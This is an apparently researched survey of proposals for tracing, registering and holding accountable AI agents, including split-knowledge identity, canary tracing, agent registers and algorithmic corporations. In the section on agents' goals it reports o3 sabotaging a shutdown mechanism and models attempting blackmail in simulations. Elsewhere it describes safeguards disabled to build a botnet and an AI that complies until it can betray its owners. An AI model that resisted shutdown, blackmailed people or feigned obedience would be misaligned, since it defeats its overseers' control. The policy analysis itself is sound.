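If one organisation holds the whole record, a single leak or dishonest employee can expose every owner in it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system that uses "split-knowledge binding", which divides the record between two government agencies so that neither can link an agent to a name by itself. The researchers helped build the system and planned to launch it publicly in the third quarter of 2026, and the lead author's company has a stake in the venture that operates it. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) reports that China also released seven national standards in June 2026 that cover, among other things, how agents identify themselves.

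Joining the system is voluntary under current law. A person proves their identity to the Ministry of Public Security through a process that includes a face check. The ministry then sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a public institution affiliated with the state's economic planning agency. The number is pairwise, so any other organisation that used the ministry's service would receive a different number for the same person.

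The person does this only once but must register each agent's public key with the Center separately. The Center then issues a signed credential confirming that the agent belongs to a verified person. Companies follow a similar process, with a state business registry in place of the ministry.

| Party | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The person's name and reference number | Which agents the person has |
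| State Information Center | The reference number and the agents linked to it | The person's name |
| China Internet Network Information Center, which issues agents' addresses | The agent's public address and key | Who owns the agent |
| A shop or other service | The agent's address and proof that a verified person owns it | Who that person is |

When an agent uses a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on its credential, and the service keeps a record. If the agent later turns out to have committed fraud, the authorities use this record to identify which agent to trace. They order the State Information Center to hand over the agent's reference number, then order the ministry to provide the name that matches it. Neither agency sees the other's records, even during the trace.

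This protects owners well against businesses, because no business holds a record that leads to a name. A thief would have to break into both agencies, and an official trying to identify someone improperly would have to go through both. However, He and colleagues acknowledge that nothing technical prevents the state from ordering both agencies to identify owners, even in bulk. The Ministry of Public Security also oversees China's police, so the police may need only the other agency's half of the record. The owner doesn't learn of the trace, and no oversight body can currently combine the two agencies' logs to check for abuse, because it would then hold both halves.

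A cryptographic version could resist abuse better. Several parties would each hold part of a key, and enough of them would have to cooperate to reveal a name. He and colleagues accept this advantage, but they expect that the state would appoint those parties too and that managing the keys nationally would be difficult. They consider their own design appropriate only where people have more to fear from companies than from the state, and where courts effectively restrain the authorities. They decline to judge whether China meets these conditions, which are crucial for a whistleblower exposing officials.

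Businesses can still track an agent, because each agent has one public address, similar to an email address, that stays the same everywhere. A pharmacy and a bookshop could therefore link the orders an agent placed with each of them, though they couldn't use the address to find its owner's other agents. The State Information Center can link all of a person's agents because they share a reference number.

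The Center can also use this number to cut off all of a person's agents without learning the person's name, but it is supposed to do so only when an authorised government agency asks. He et al. haven't settled which agencies may ask or how the owner could appeal.

A trace may also lead to the wrong person, because a criminal could pay or coerce someone into passing the identity check, then use that person's registration for any number of agents. Victims can't look for the owner themselves, and the authorities may not start a trace over a loss as small as the price of one hotel room.

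### Tracing an agent that nobody registered

Even an unregistered agent often leaves a record with the company that hosts its model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) calls this company the vendor. The vendor logs what the agent sends to the model and which customer account it came from, but doesn't see what the agent does elsewhere. The victim sees the agent's actions but doesn't have those logs. In the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face detected the break-in, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own evaluation. The attack could be traced to OpenAI only once the two investigations were connected.

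Chocron and colleagues propose connecting such records by planting a marker, which they call a canary, in something the agent will read. Suppose an unknown agent keeps sending abusive messages to the hotel's staff:

1. The hotel reports the messages to an authorised investigator, such as the police or an email provider's abuse team.
2. The investigator puts an invented reference code in the hotel's next reply and notes when the agent receives it.
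3. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the code enters the vendor's log.
4. The investigator asks each participating vendor to search for the code in a short period around that time.
5. The vendor that finds it identifies the session and the customer account. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or give the details to the investigator, if necessary after a legal order.

The vendors do the searching, so the investigator doesn't see other customers' conversations. The hotel may not always need to plant a marker, because any long enough text that only this agent was reading at the time can serve as one. A booking confirmation number might be enough.

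An exact code may not reach the model intact. A voice agent might mishear it, or an agent might replace old messages with a summary. Chocron and colleagues also tested markers based on meaning and style, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. Any one of these features appears in many sessions, so the investigator secretly picks several at random. The vendor then uses a classifier, a program trained to recognise the features, to find sessions in which enough of them occur together.

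The researchers tried the method in three settings. They generated 200,000 conversations between people and agents, added markers to some of them and used about 180,000 unmarked ones to measure false matches. They also put markers in 10,000 real web pages and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages. Finally, they had an agent solve fifteen hacking puzzles on websites built for the experiment.

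When the agent's operator wasn't trying to avoid detection, the search for exact codes recovered every one planted in the conversations and the hacking puzzles. On web pages, success depended more on where the code was, because some agents discard parts of a page before passing it to the model.

Markers based on meaning and style also found most of the marked sessions, but they produced false matches. The table shows the results with five markers and no attempt at evasion.

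| Setting | Markers required for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking puzzles | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Even a low rate of false matches is a problem if the vendor has many customers. If 10,000 unmarked conversations took place during the search period, a rate of 1.5% would produce 150 false matches. A stricter test, which required six of nine markers to match, lowered the rate to 0.2%, or 20 false matches, but it found only 79% of the marked conversations.

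Such a match is therefore a lead to investigate and wouldn't by itself justify suspending an account. Chocron and colleagues intend the result to be a ranked list for the vendor's staff to review. They note that in the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the marked examples easier to find.

Operators who know about the method can make it less reliable, especially in conversations, though doing so may make their agents less effective. The investigator must get a marker to the agent, which is difficult if nobody knows where it will go next. The vendor must also have kept its logs, and Chan and colleagues report that some vendors promise business customers not to keep any. The method doesn't cover agents whose models run entirely on their owners' hardware.

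A correct match may not lead directly to the owner either. If the hotel traced Maria's assistant this way, the vendor would probably find the travel company's account, and the travel company would have to look for Maria in its own records.

Honest users don't have to register anything, but vendors may search their sessions because somebody else's agent misbehaved. An investigator could also put a marker on a dissident website to find out whose agents read it. Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors accept tracing requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate reason, limit how many requests each party can make, and keep records for audit. These safeguards would do little against a government that authorises its own requests.

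### Trust, costs and gaps

| | Pairwise identifiers | Split-knowledge binding | Planted markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | The registry, the escrow holder and the courts | Two agencies of the same state and the authorities that can compel them | The model vendors and the investigators allowed to request searches |
| Cost to honest users | Registering their agents and letting a registry hold sensitive data | A face check and a separate registration for each agent | Searches of their sessions and a risk of false matches |
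| Agents missed | Unregistered agents | Unregistered agents | Agents on private hardware, agents that never receive a marker, and agents whose vendors keep no logs |

Like other ID schemes, the two registration schemes work best when the owner has no reason to hide. Planted markers depend less on the owner's honesty, because even a fraudster may need a vendor's model.

The approaches could also be combined. A bank could require an identifier before it transfers money, and investigators could use markers to trace agents that have none. Both methods would still miss unregistered agents running on private hardware, whether their owners were criminals or people who didn't want a company to read their letters.

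## Registration of agents as a legal requirement

Most of the tracing methods above miss agents that nobody has registered, and some researchers would therefore make registration compulsory.

Registering an agent is different from identifying it. The booking company can name its reservation agent `booker-5:k7` and sign every request with that name without telling any authority that the agent exists. A system can also be registered without being identifiable when it acts. The European Union requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register themselves and their systems in a database before selling them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that an entry shows that a system exists and who provides it, but has no connection to what the system does when it runs. A hotel dealing with one of these systems could use the database only if the system also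 identified its entry.

A legal requirement to register agents would need somebody to file an entry and the agent to show which entry is its own. Many proposals would also require businesses to check the entry.

### From models to agents

Gillian Hadfield has made the most developed argument for compulsory registration, which she first applied to models. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers tell a government office how large their most advanced models are, how they trained them, on what data, and what the models can do. At the time, governments knew only what the companies chose to publish. The threshold for registration would be slightly above GPT-4, then the leading model. Developers wouldn't have to pass any test or hand over the model, and the office would keep the details confidential, but it would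 be illegal to offer or use an unregistered model. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a report written in collaboration with Cuéllar and O'Reilly, proposed a framework for such registries.

In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, published in *Fortune* in October, Hadfield (2024) worries less about an AI whose goal is to destroy humanity than about large numbers of agents joining the economy with no rules about who is responsible for them. Anyone starting a company has to file its name, its address and the name of someone who can be served with a lawsuit, but an agent can open a shop without filing any of these.

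Hadfield's article in the journal PNAS, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), distinguishes model registers from agent registers. A model register's contents can stay secret because its purpose is to inform the government, whereas people with a legal claim must be able to use an agent register to find out whom to sue. Such an agent register is more open than the pseudonymous registries, which release a name only to authorised parties.

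### Why a claim needs a defendant

Hadfield's argument for registering agents has roughly five steps:

1. Markets work because people can enforce property rights and contracts, if necessary in court.
2. To sue, a claimant has to know who the defendant is and where to deliver the legal papers.
3. Claimants can find people and companies because the law makes them register a name and address.
4. An agent that works alone for days may deal with outsiders who have no idea who started it.
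5. The law should therefore require a register that links every such agent to an accountable party.

A company's registration lists someone who will accept legal papers for it, so a customer with a complaint doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield wants people who deal with AI agents to have the same convenience.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a handbook chapter for economists, that legal identity became important when trade and cities grew and people began dealing with strangers. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or go to court over a contract. In China, the Qin dynasty imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE to collect taxes and conscript people. The Athenian example supports the argument for registration, but the Chinese one mainly shows that states register people for their own purposes, which might worry anyone asked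 to register an agent.

In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan writes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but always with human officeholders whom the law could locate, question and replace. AI agents, by contrast, can act without legal status, and sometimes without any identifiable human who is responsible.

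The fourth step doesn't fit every agent. Maria's hotel booking carries her name and card number, so the hotel can find her without a register. Hadfield acknowledges that users of the agents available in mid-2025 could be found the same way, because they had to enter their own details for every purchase. The step fits better if the agent runs a business. Hadfield borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who proposed testing whether an agent could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months.

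Suppose Maria gives an agent a smaller task of this kind, selling suitcases online. The agent opens a web shop, orders stock from a supplier and takes deposits from customers. If the suitcases never arrive, the customers have a web address and the name the agent chose for the shop. They may be able to trace the payments to Maria, but few people would do that to recover a 50-euro deposit. Hadfield argues that people enforce their rights less often when enforcement is expensive, which weakens the deterrent.

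Finding Maria may not be enough to win the case. Courts usually hold people responsible for harm they should have foreseen, and Maria may have had no reason to expect the agent to sell suitcases it hadn't bought. Hadfield predicts that courts would find it very hard to hold the human responsible for everything an agent does. Hadfield and Koh add that ordinary agency law makes a principal responsible only for what the agent had actual or apparent authority to do.

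A register needs a liability rule to go with it, because claimants can only use the register to find out where to send legal papers. Legislators could make the user or the model's developer liable even without fault, or they could allow claimants to sue the agent itself.

### Checking registration and switching an agent off

Hadfield would also require anyone who deals with an agent to check its registration, just as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work. In the version of the proposal that covers models, commercial buyers who skipped the check would face penalties. Developers, including those abroad whom the government can't easily reach, would then need to register to keep their customers. Buyers' checks would also help the government find unregistered models.

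The duty to check also lets the authorities use registration as what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". If they revoke the registration of Maria's suitcase agent, the supplier stops shipping to it and the payment company stops accepting money for it. The agent's software may still be running on a computer that nobody has found, but it can no longer do business. Hadfield would use this against agents that have broken the law or that don't meet any training standards legislators may set.

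Revoking an agent's registration stops only activities that need a law-abiding counterparty. An agent that sends abusive messages or breaks into computers could continue without registration. Revocation also takes effect only when businesses next check the agent's status. Hadfield suggests that buyers of a model might check its status every time they send it a request. Checking agents that often would add to the privacy risks of a central registry.

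Arbel and colleagues also want duties on both sides and suggest harsher penalties. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm, unregistered agents could lose access to banks and payment services, and presenting false credentials could be a crime. They compare the check to a card payment, in which the shop learns that the card is valid but only the bank knows whose it is. They don't expect market pressure alone to be enough, because people often benefit from dealing anonymously.

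However, the hotel often can't tell agents from people. Under Arbel and colleagues' rules, a person shopping online would face only the checks that exist today, so an agent could avoid the requirement by posing as a person. If the penalties for missing an agent are high, the hotel may start asking everybody for identification. The 2026 AI Frontiers article that proposed pairwise identifiers warns of this kind of burden on people who have to prove they aren't AI. The duty seems most practical for banks and other businesses that already verify every customer.

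The effect of revoking a registration also depends on how much one entry covers. If the travel company has a single entry for its whole deployment, revoking it over one hijacked assistant would cut off thousands of customers. With a separate entry for each instance, the company could replace a revoked agent with a new copy almost immediately. Hadfield recognises that agents can copy themselves, disappear and reappear, but considers this a kind of problem that law solves by drawing artificial boundaries. For example, a partnership may have to dissolve formally before it legally ceases to exist.

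Blycha and colleagues propose that the registrar refuse new registrations from anyone whose earlier agents have lost their registration. That would stop the travel company from registering a copy of its agent. But it would severely penalize a company with thousands of agents for one failure, so the registrar would need a way to distinguish a careless deployer from an unlucky one.

Hadfield and Koh also ask how long a bad record should last, for instance if an agent broke a contract by accident. A lasting record gives agents' owners a reason to prevent misconduct, since future counterparties can see it. Yet some economic models suggest that erasing old records can help, partly because customers otherwise favour the few agents with long, good histories. Whether records are permanent or periodically erased, agents must not be able to erase or falsify their own.

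### Registration in exchange for limited liability

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, would encourage deployers to register by offering them something in return. The model is company law. People who invest in a company can normally lose only what they put in, even if the company owes far more, and they get this protection because the company is registered. Werbach proposes three tiers of registration for agents. Blycha and colleagues describe what each involves:

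| Tier | What the deployer registers or provides | What this achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A unique identifier | The agent becomes visible to the legal system |
| Standard | The agent's function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy | The deployer receives legal protections |
| Full | A surety bond and a contract for resolving disputes | Claimants have money to claim against and a procedure for claiming it |

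A surety bond guarantees in advance that money will be available for claims. In Werbach's scheme, the deployer posts the bond through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can release money when set conditions are met. The dispute contract is "Ricardian", meaning both people and software can read it.

The sanction also comes from company law. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", meaning they ignore limited liability and make the owners pay. They may do this if the owners used the company for fraud or left it with too little money for its likely debts. Werbach would allow the same sanction for agents. If the travel company registered an agent as a price-comparison tool and then had it trade shares, a court might remove the company's protection.

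Werbach expects the scheme to sustain itself without a government mandate. Registered information would help insurers estimate risks and sell policies for agents, and that insurance would give deployers another reason to register. But a deployer can't limit what it owes to strangers just by announcing a cap, so legislators or courts would presumably have to recognise the cap.

A liability cap is also valuable only to people who expect to be liable. If Hadfield is right that courts will often excuse people for an agent's unforeseeable acts, deployers have less reason to seek protection against claims over those acts. Stricter liability for unregistered agents would make Werbach's offer more attractive, but like Zittrain's liability cap, it would do little to persuade fraudsters to register.

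The hotel might not welcome the bargain, because it has to bear any loss above the deployer's cap. It could claim against a bond if the agent were fully registered, but the protections begin at the standard tier, which doesn't require a bond.

### The register in the Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues published their scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in November 2026. It starts with the register, which would link each agent to an identified person or company. Software attached to the agent would then check every significant act against machine-readable contracts and permissions, and block any act that broke the rules.

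Under these proposals, owners would register agents at creation, because otherwise there is no record of who authorised what an agent did before it was registered. A sub-agent would need its own entry before its first act, listed under the agent that started it. When Maria's assistant starts a sub-agent to compare prices, the sub-agent's entry, `travel-1:b1`, would be listed under the assistant's, `travel-1:a3`, and both would lead to the same responsible party.

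Anyone could look up an agent in the public register, but could not search by a person's name. The entry would show that the agent is registered, that an identified party is responsible for it and whether its registration has been revoked. Only the registrar would hold the party's name, and would disclose it as the law provides. The agent's permissions, contracts and detailed history would stay in a separate private system. The public register would therefore be closer to a pseudonymous registry than to the open record Hadfield has in mind, and would contain less about the agent than Werbach's standard tier.

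Revocation goes through the private system first. It notifies the checking software of the agent and its counterparties, cancels the permissions of any sub-agents that depend on the agent, and then updates the public register. A business that misses the notice can keep dealing with the agent only until the agent's current credential expires.

Fast notice also matters to the principal. If Maria withdraws her agent's authority, she may still be bound by a deal it makes afterwards with a supplier who acts in good faith and doesn't know about the withdrawal. Under Blycha and colleagues' scheme, businesses could agree in their contracts that a recorded revocation counts as notice. Legislation would have to determine whether it also counts as notice to anyone outside those contracts, which is an argument for a legal register.

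This scheme aims to block breaches before they happen, whereas Werbach's deals with them afterwards through liability, bonds and dispute resolution. It also requires much more of everyone, because each agent needs the checking software and both sides have to use compatible systems. An agent copied onto private hardware outside the scheme has no entry, and its only obstacle is that participating businesses refuse to deal with it. Blycha and colleagues accept that the benefits depend on how many agents are registered, so they want registration to be a condition of deployment from the start, before unregistered agents become common.

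The government could run the register or accredit an independent operator. Blycha and colleagues insist that the operator be independent of AI companies and deployers. A company called Nooriam developed the two protocols that the scheme relies on and maintains them for now, though a standards body could later take control. Detailed technical specifications and tests of whether the scheme works are still to come.

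### Whether existing law is enough

A common objection is that existing law already determines who is responsible. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A reader commenting on the article in AI Frontiers cites the EU's AI Act, under which a company that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system, or substantially modifies one, takes on the duties of its provider. These duties apply whether or not the company registered anything, but the rule covers only high-risk systems.

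Desai and Riedl (2026) also question the need for new law, arguing that ordinary software engineering already addresses several of the worries about agents, and arguably controls software better than the law controls human agents. They point especially to client-server systems, in which a program has to request a service from another computer, which can refuse. A hotel's booking system, for example, could reject any request for more than five rooms, whoever sent it.

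Such limits would prevent some harm, but they wouldn't help Maria's suitcase customers recover their deposits. The legal examples also assume that the claimant knows which company to complain about, as Air Canada's customer knew whose chatbot had given the information. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) calls the problem of not knowing who is behind an agent the "identification bottleneck". Scholars disagree about whether users or developers should pay, and whether they should pay only if they were negligent, but courts can't apply any of these rules to an agent that nobody can identify. A paper from the Singapore regulator IMDA lists factors for dividing a loss among several parties, such as who benefits from the agent and whether it was reasonable to rely on it, but a court would still have to know who those parties were.

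The objection is strongest for agents from large companies. If most agent traffic comes from Meta and OpenAI, as HUMAN Security's figures suggest, a claimant often has a good idea of whom to contact first. A register would help claimants more with small deployers and self-hosted agents, whose owners are harder to find, though these owners may also be harder to persuade to register.

### Outdated entries and the cost to honest operators

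Entries can also go out of date. The travel company may change its model, give its agent new tools or move to another address, and a register with millions of entries would need constant correction. How serious this is depends on what the register is for. A claimant delivering legal papers needs only the responsible party's current name and address, which change less often than the agent. Werbach's standard tier would be harder to maintain because an agent's function, data access and autonomy can all change with a software update. An insurer relying on an old entry might misjudge the risk.

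Blycha and colleagues partly address this by checking that the running agent still matches its registered state before relying on the entry. The check could catch a changed model but wouldn't reveal that the responsible company had closed, so someone would still have to keep the entry for the company itself up to date.

The people who comply with a registration law may be the least likely to cause trouble. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly concede in their 2023 proposal that most or all of those who register a model will mean no harm. They argue that registration is still useful because those who avoid such a simple requirement stand out and may deserve police attention. This argument is more convincing for large models, which only a few companies can build, than for agents. If millions of people run agents, many unregistered ones will belong to hobbyists who forgot or never heard of the rule,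 so the police would learn little from a missing entry.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence, Cuéllar and colleagues, examines registration as one of several ways to regulate AI. It warns that the criteria for registration may not track risk, and that running a register would mean dealing with a large number of entries, evasion and poor coordination between government agencies. It also warns that some AI regulation could favour powerful incumbents. The essay is about AI models and their developers, but the number of entries would probably be a bigger problem for a register of agents. Hadfield tries to limit the burden on model developers by asking only for information that a well-run company should already have. But a person running one agent at home has no compliance staff, so even a short form could be a nuisance.

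### Private registers

Private registers, such as Hadfield and colleagues' voluntary scheme of pairwise identifiers, might avoid some of these drawbacks. Hadfield and Koh note that merchants supported trade through private records and clubs long before modern regulators existed. A merchant who cheated could lose future business even if no court punished him.

Hadfield replies in the PNAS article that private schemes can manage relations only between the parties to a deal and among their own members. If the travel company and the hotel both belong to a scheme, they can agree to use its register, accept its decisions and exclude members who break the rules. But a woman whose inbox fills with spam from the travel company's agent has no contract with the scheme, and it may have no duty to tell her who is responsible. Competing schemes could also divide the market, so that members of one would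 not recognize an agent's registration with another. Hadfield concludes that protecting third parties requires public registration.

A public register run by a single country has a similar limit, because an agent may operate from abroad. Hadfield would address this, at least for models, by making registration a condition of selling to local businesses. Blycha and colleagues would let each country run its own register in a common format, so that a hotel in Lisbon could check an agent registered in Australia. Australian law would still determine whether the registrar disclosed the owner's name to the hotel.

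## Whether the law should identify the human owner or the agent itself

Hadfield's and Werbach's registers link each agent to a person or company that a claimant can sue. Arbel and colleagues call this thin identity and compare it to a bank's duty to know its customers. They argue that the law will also need thick identity, which picks out the agents themselves. Thick identity means sorting models, copies and sub-agents into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals, so that a court can sanction the unit that caused the harm.

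### Counting agents by their goals

Arbel and colleagues tell a story in which a home assistant's helpers get onto a defence contractor's network. The only clue to who approved the connection is a name, "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". Both the family's Alexa and a network-mapping service called MeshBoost seem to have been sending instructions to that build, so it could have been working for either. The culprit might even be a stranger who disabled the safeguards on a GPT-7 agent and told it to build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. In that version, the GPT-7 agent started fifteen copies of Qwen, an open-source Chinese model, which tricked a Claude agent that had no part in the plan.

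The thin problem is to find an agent's human owner, and the thick problem is to work out which agents were pursuing the same goal. Arbel and colleagues explain why the thick problem matters with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and sign her own property over to Betty, and only punishing both will work.

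Goals are much harder to establish for AI agents than for twins. Copies of one model may have different instructions, and agents from rival companies may have the same goal. Parts of an agent can also change until little of the original is left. Investigators mostly have to infer goals from behaviour, but two agents can behave alike for different reasons.

There is some evidence that models treat their own copies differently from themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model itself. Several models resisted more when told that the machine held their only copy. But the wording change affected only o3, and the warning about the only copy had a smaller effect, so the tests are weak evidence for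 any general rule about which copies should be grouped together.

### The case for sanctioning agents

Suppose Maria asks an agent to organise a poetry reading. The agent has to choose a venue, decide whom to invite and deal with clashing schedules. If Maria had to review each decision, she might as well organise the event herself.

The agent's goals may also differ from Maria's. They result from its training, the deployer's instructions, her request and whatever it encounters while working. Arbel and colleagues compare training to scolding a puppy for urinating indoors, which may teach it only to avoid the living room. In simulations that set a model's goals against each other, some leading models attempted blackmail. An owner who has taken reasonable care may therefore be unable to foresee or prevent the harm. The owner may also be abroad, dead or too poor to pay.

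The law already deals with a similar problem among people. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, it would be perverse to hold only Walmart liable, because the company can't watch every employee all the time, while the employee knows the plan and can choose not to carry it out.

Arbel and colleagues argue that legal penalties could influence AI agents because agents already avoid methods that work poorly. An agent that finds a tool too slow will try another, so they expect it to also avoid a method that is likely to bring a fine. Their online simulation lets visitors vary the legal penalties and see how language models respond.

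Avoiding a penalty in a simulation shows that a model can take penalties into account. To be deterred in practice, an agent must also know about the real penalty, and the penalty must affect something the agent is still trying to achieve. A sanction therefore needs a target that lasts longer than the task and has something to lose. Maria's assistant may finish booking her hotel in an hour, and a judgment against it a year later can't interfere with that booking.

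### How an algorithmic corporation would work

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. AI agents would run it and humans would own it. The law would require the owners to disclose their ownership and publicly record any change to it.

Maria might set up an A-corp with 1,000 euros to handle her travel. She gives its private key to her assistant, which becomes the manager and can commit the company to anything the law allows. The assistant then issues narrower permissions to other agents, such as allowing the reservation agent to spend 300 euros on a hotel.

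A public register would list the A-corp, its owners and its public keys. It could also list the limits on each key, including the largest permitted payment, the markets covered and the expiry date. When the reservation agent signs its request, the hotel checks the signature and limits against the register, much as it would check a chain of delegation credentials. The hotel doesn't need to know whether the agent is the same one that wrote yesterday, or how many copies are running.

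The A-corp's certificate also determines who is legally responsible for an agent's acts. If an agent acts under the certificate, the law treats the act as the A-corp's, even if a sub-agent disobeyed instructions. The A-corp is not legally responsible for acts performed without the certificate.

This rule works well for contracts, because the hotel can refuse an unsigned booking. It works less well in the home-network story, where the agents got onto other people's networks with default passwords and nobody asked them for a certificate. A log of signed permissions might show which agent was assigned to look for networks. But if only signed acts count, an agent could break in without signing and leave the victim with no A-corp to sue. Courts would need a separate rule for harms that don't require the victim's cooperation.

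Owners would normally have limited liability. Arbel and colleagues, like Werbach, expect this to encourage registration. They also think that making owners pay for harm they couldn't have prevented has no deterrent effect. Courts could still pierce the corporate veil, for example if an owner mixed the A-corp's funds with personal ones, and an owner who ordered wrongdoing would have no protection. Arbel and colleagues would accept wider liability if experience showed a need for it.

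### Why scarce resources might produce coherent agents

An A-corp gives a court something to sue, but it doesn't yet guarantee that the agents inside share a goal. Arbel and colleagues expect this to follow from what they call the resource constraint thesis:

1. Whatever an agent's goal is, it needs resources, above all computing power, without which it can't run.
2. Its A-corp holds those resources, and courts can take them to pay for harm.
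3. An agent that holds the main key therefore risks its own goal if it shares control with an agent that wants something else.
4. It will give broad powers only to agents whose goals match its own, and narrow, supervised tasks to the rest.
5. Managers who misjudge this will waste the company's money until it can no longer pay for computing power. The surviving A-corps will be those that act coherently.

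For example, one Claude agent holds the key and has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul, while another Claude agent wants to book one to Copenhagen. The first can't be sure whether the second is a partner or a rival. It might let the second research taxis to the airport, then give it more authority if it proves reliable. Nobody outside the company has to find out either agent's goals.

The argument is an economic prediction, and its last step holds only if failure costs an A-corp money. But Maria might top up a badly run A-corp because she still needs a hotel, or withdraw the money from a well-run one. Arbel and colleagues mention that owners might withdraw money, and suggest that they might let their agents spend some of it on the agents' own goals, as a kind of salary. A coherent A-corp can also behave badly. If its agents all cooperated in fraud, it would be thickly identified and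 would survive until somebody caught it.

The thesis also assumes that agents can't easily get computing power elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues argue that sellers would rather deal with registered A-corps, which they can sue over unpaid bills, than with an escaped copy of a model that has no legal existence. But an agent could still use stolen machines.

### Why registration would have to be compulsory

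A hotel that wants to be paid has reason to prefer an agent with an A-corp behind it. Arbel and colleagues still expect voluntary adoption to fall short. Some people prefer to deal anonymously, and many victims never choose to deal with an agent. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, for example, has no chance to check its credentials. Agents can also lie about belonging to an A-corp. Even an honest business may avoid checking, since it costs money and ignorance may protect the business from blame.

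The A-corp proposal would therefore eventually require any AI agent that takes economically significant actions to work through a registered A-corp, and would enforce this by making businesses check that it does. A lighter version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and driving. Existing state company registries could run the scheme, though a national register would be more uniform. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that people govern through software on a blockchain. A-corps would also let software replace human management, but without the anonymity that blockchains usually offer.

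### Objections to giving agents a legal identity

One objection to penalizing agents is that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain, which agents may not. Arbel and colleagues reply that they use "goal" only to describe behaviour. An agent has a goal if it reliably acts to bring about some result, and a penalty can make that result harder to reach whether or not the agent feels anything. This reply avoids anthropomorphism, but the proposal then depends on how agents respond to lawsuits, which nobody has tested on a real A-corp.

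Others fear that an AI might behave well until it is powerful enough to betray its owners, and that an A-corp would help it collect the resources to do so. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts can at least see and confiscate an A-corp's property. They add that an AI that can prosper legally has less to gain from rebelling, and that other A-corps that profit from an orderly market would have reason to help stop it. They don't claim that this solves the problem. An AI that obeys only while sanctions can hurt it would also build a good record as a company, so that record would be weak evidence of how it will behave later.

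A slower danger is that A-corps could come to own much of the economy and leave people with little power. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to a few AI companies instead. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, and voters could ban them from critical sectors or limit their size. This reply assumes that elected governments will remain willing and able to regulate very wealthy companies.

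Some legal scholars reject the idea that the law should identify the agent itself. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin, who says the key question is "how to allocate rights and duties among *human beings*" when AI systems cause harm. On this view, thin identity is all the law needs. Lynn LoPucki would go further and ban algorithms from running businesses, arguing that such businesses would mainly be useful for crime. Hadfield and colleagues are less categorical, but note that existing liability, property and company law may be enough to hold someone responsible for an agent without giving the agent any rights.

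Much of this disagreement is about whether holding owners liable does any good when they couldn't have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues think it doesn't, but an owner who must pay regardless of fault can still choose a safer agent, give it a smaller budget or decide not to use one. Such an owner also compensates the victim, which an A-corp with an empty account can't do.

Hadfield and colleagues worry that owners could escape liability by shifting it onto an agent. If Maria's suitcase shop were an A-corp with 500 euros in the bank and its agent took 20,000 euros in deposits, customers could recover only 500 euros between them unless a court held Maria personally liable. A minimum capital requirement or compulsory insurance would reduce this risk. Neither depends on thick identity, and someone who agrees with Balkin could support both, along with the A-corp's public list of owners.

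### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would allow companies run entirely by AI agents. Such a company would have to declare its automation in its charter and include "Automatizada" in its name, according to Arbel and colleagues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. It would pay from its own assets for harm its agents caused. Its owners would have limited liability, and it would get tax breaks, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Argentina, nella riforma Milei società gestite dall’AI con responsabilità limitata* (2026).

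Arbel and colleagues like the idea but call the naming rule "a label, not a leash". The bill has no register of agents' keys and doesn't require companies to disclose who ultimately owns them, so a victim could sue an automated company but might be unable to show that the agent that caused the harm belonged to it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that legal personhood would open the financial, economic and political systems to AI. Arbel and colleagues think registration, disclosure and revocable credentials would answer this objection. Those measures would make A-corps easier to control but do less about the political influence that wealth can buy.

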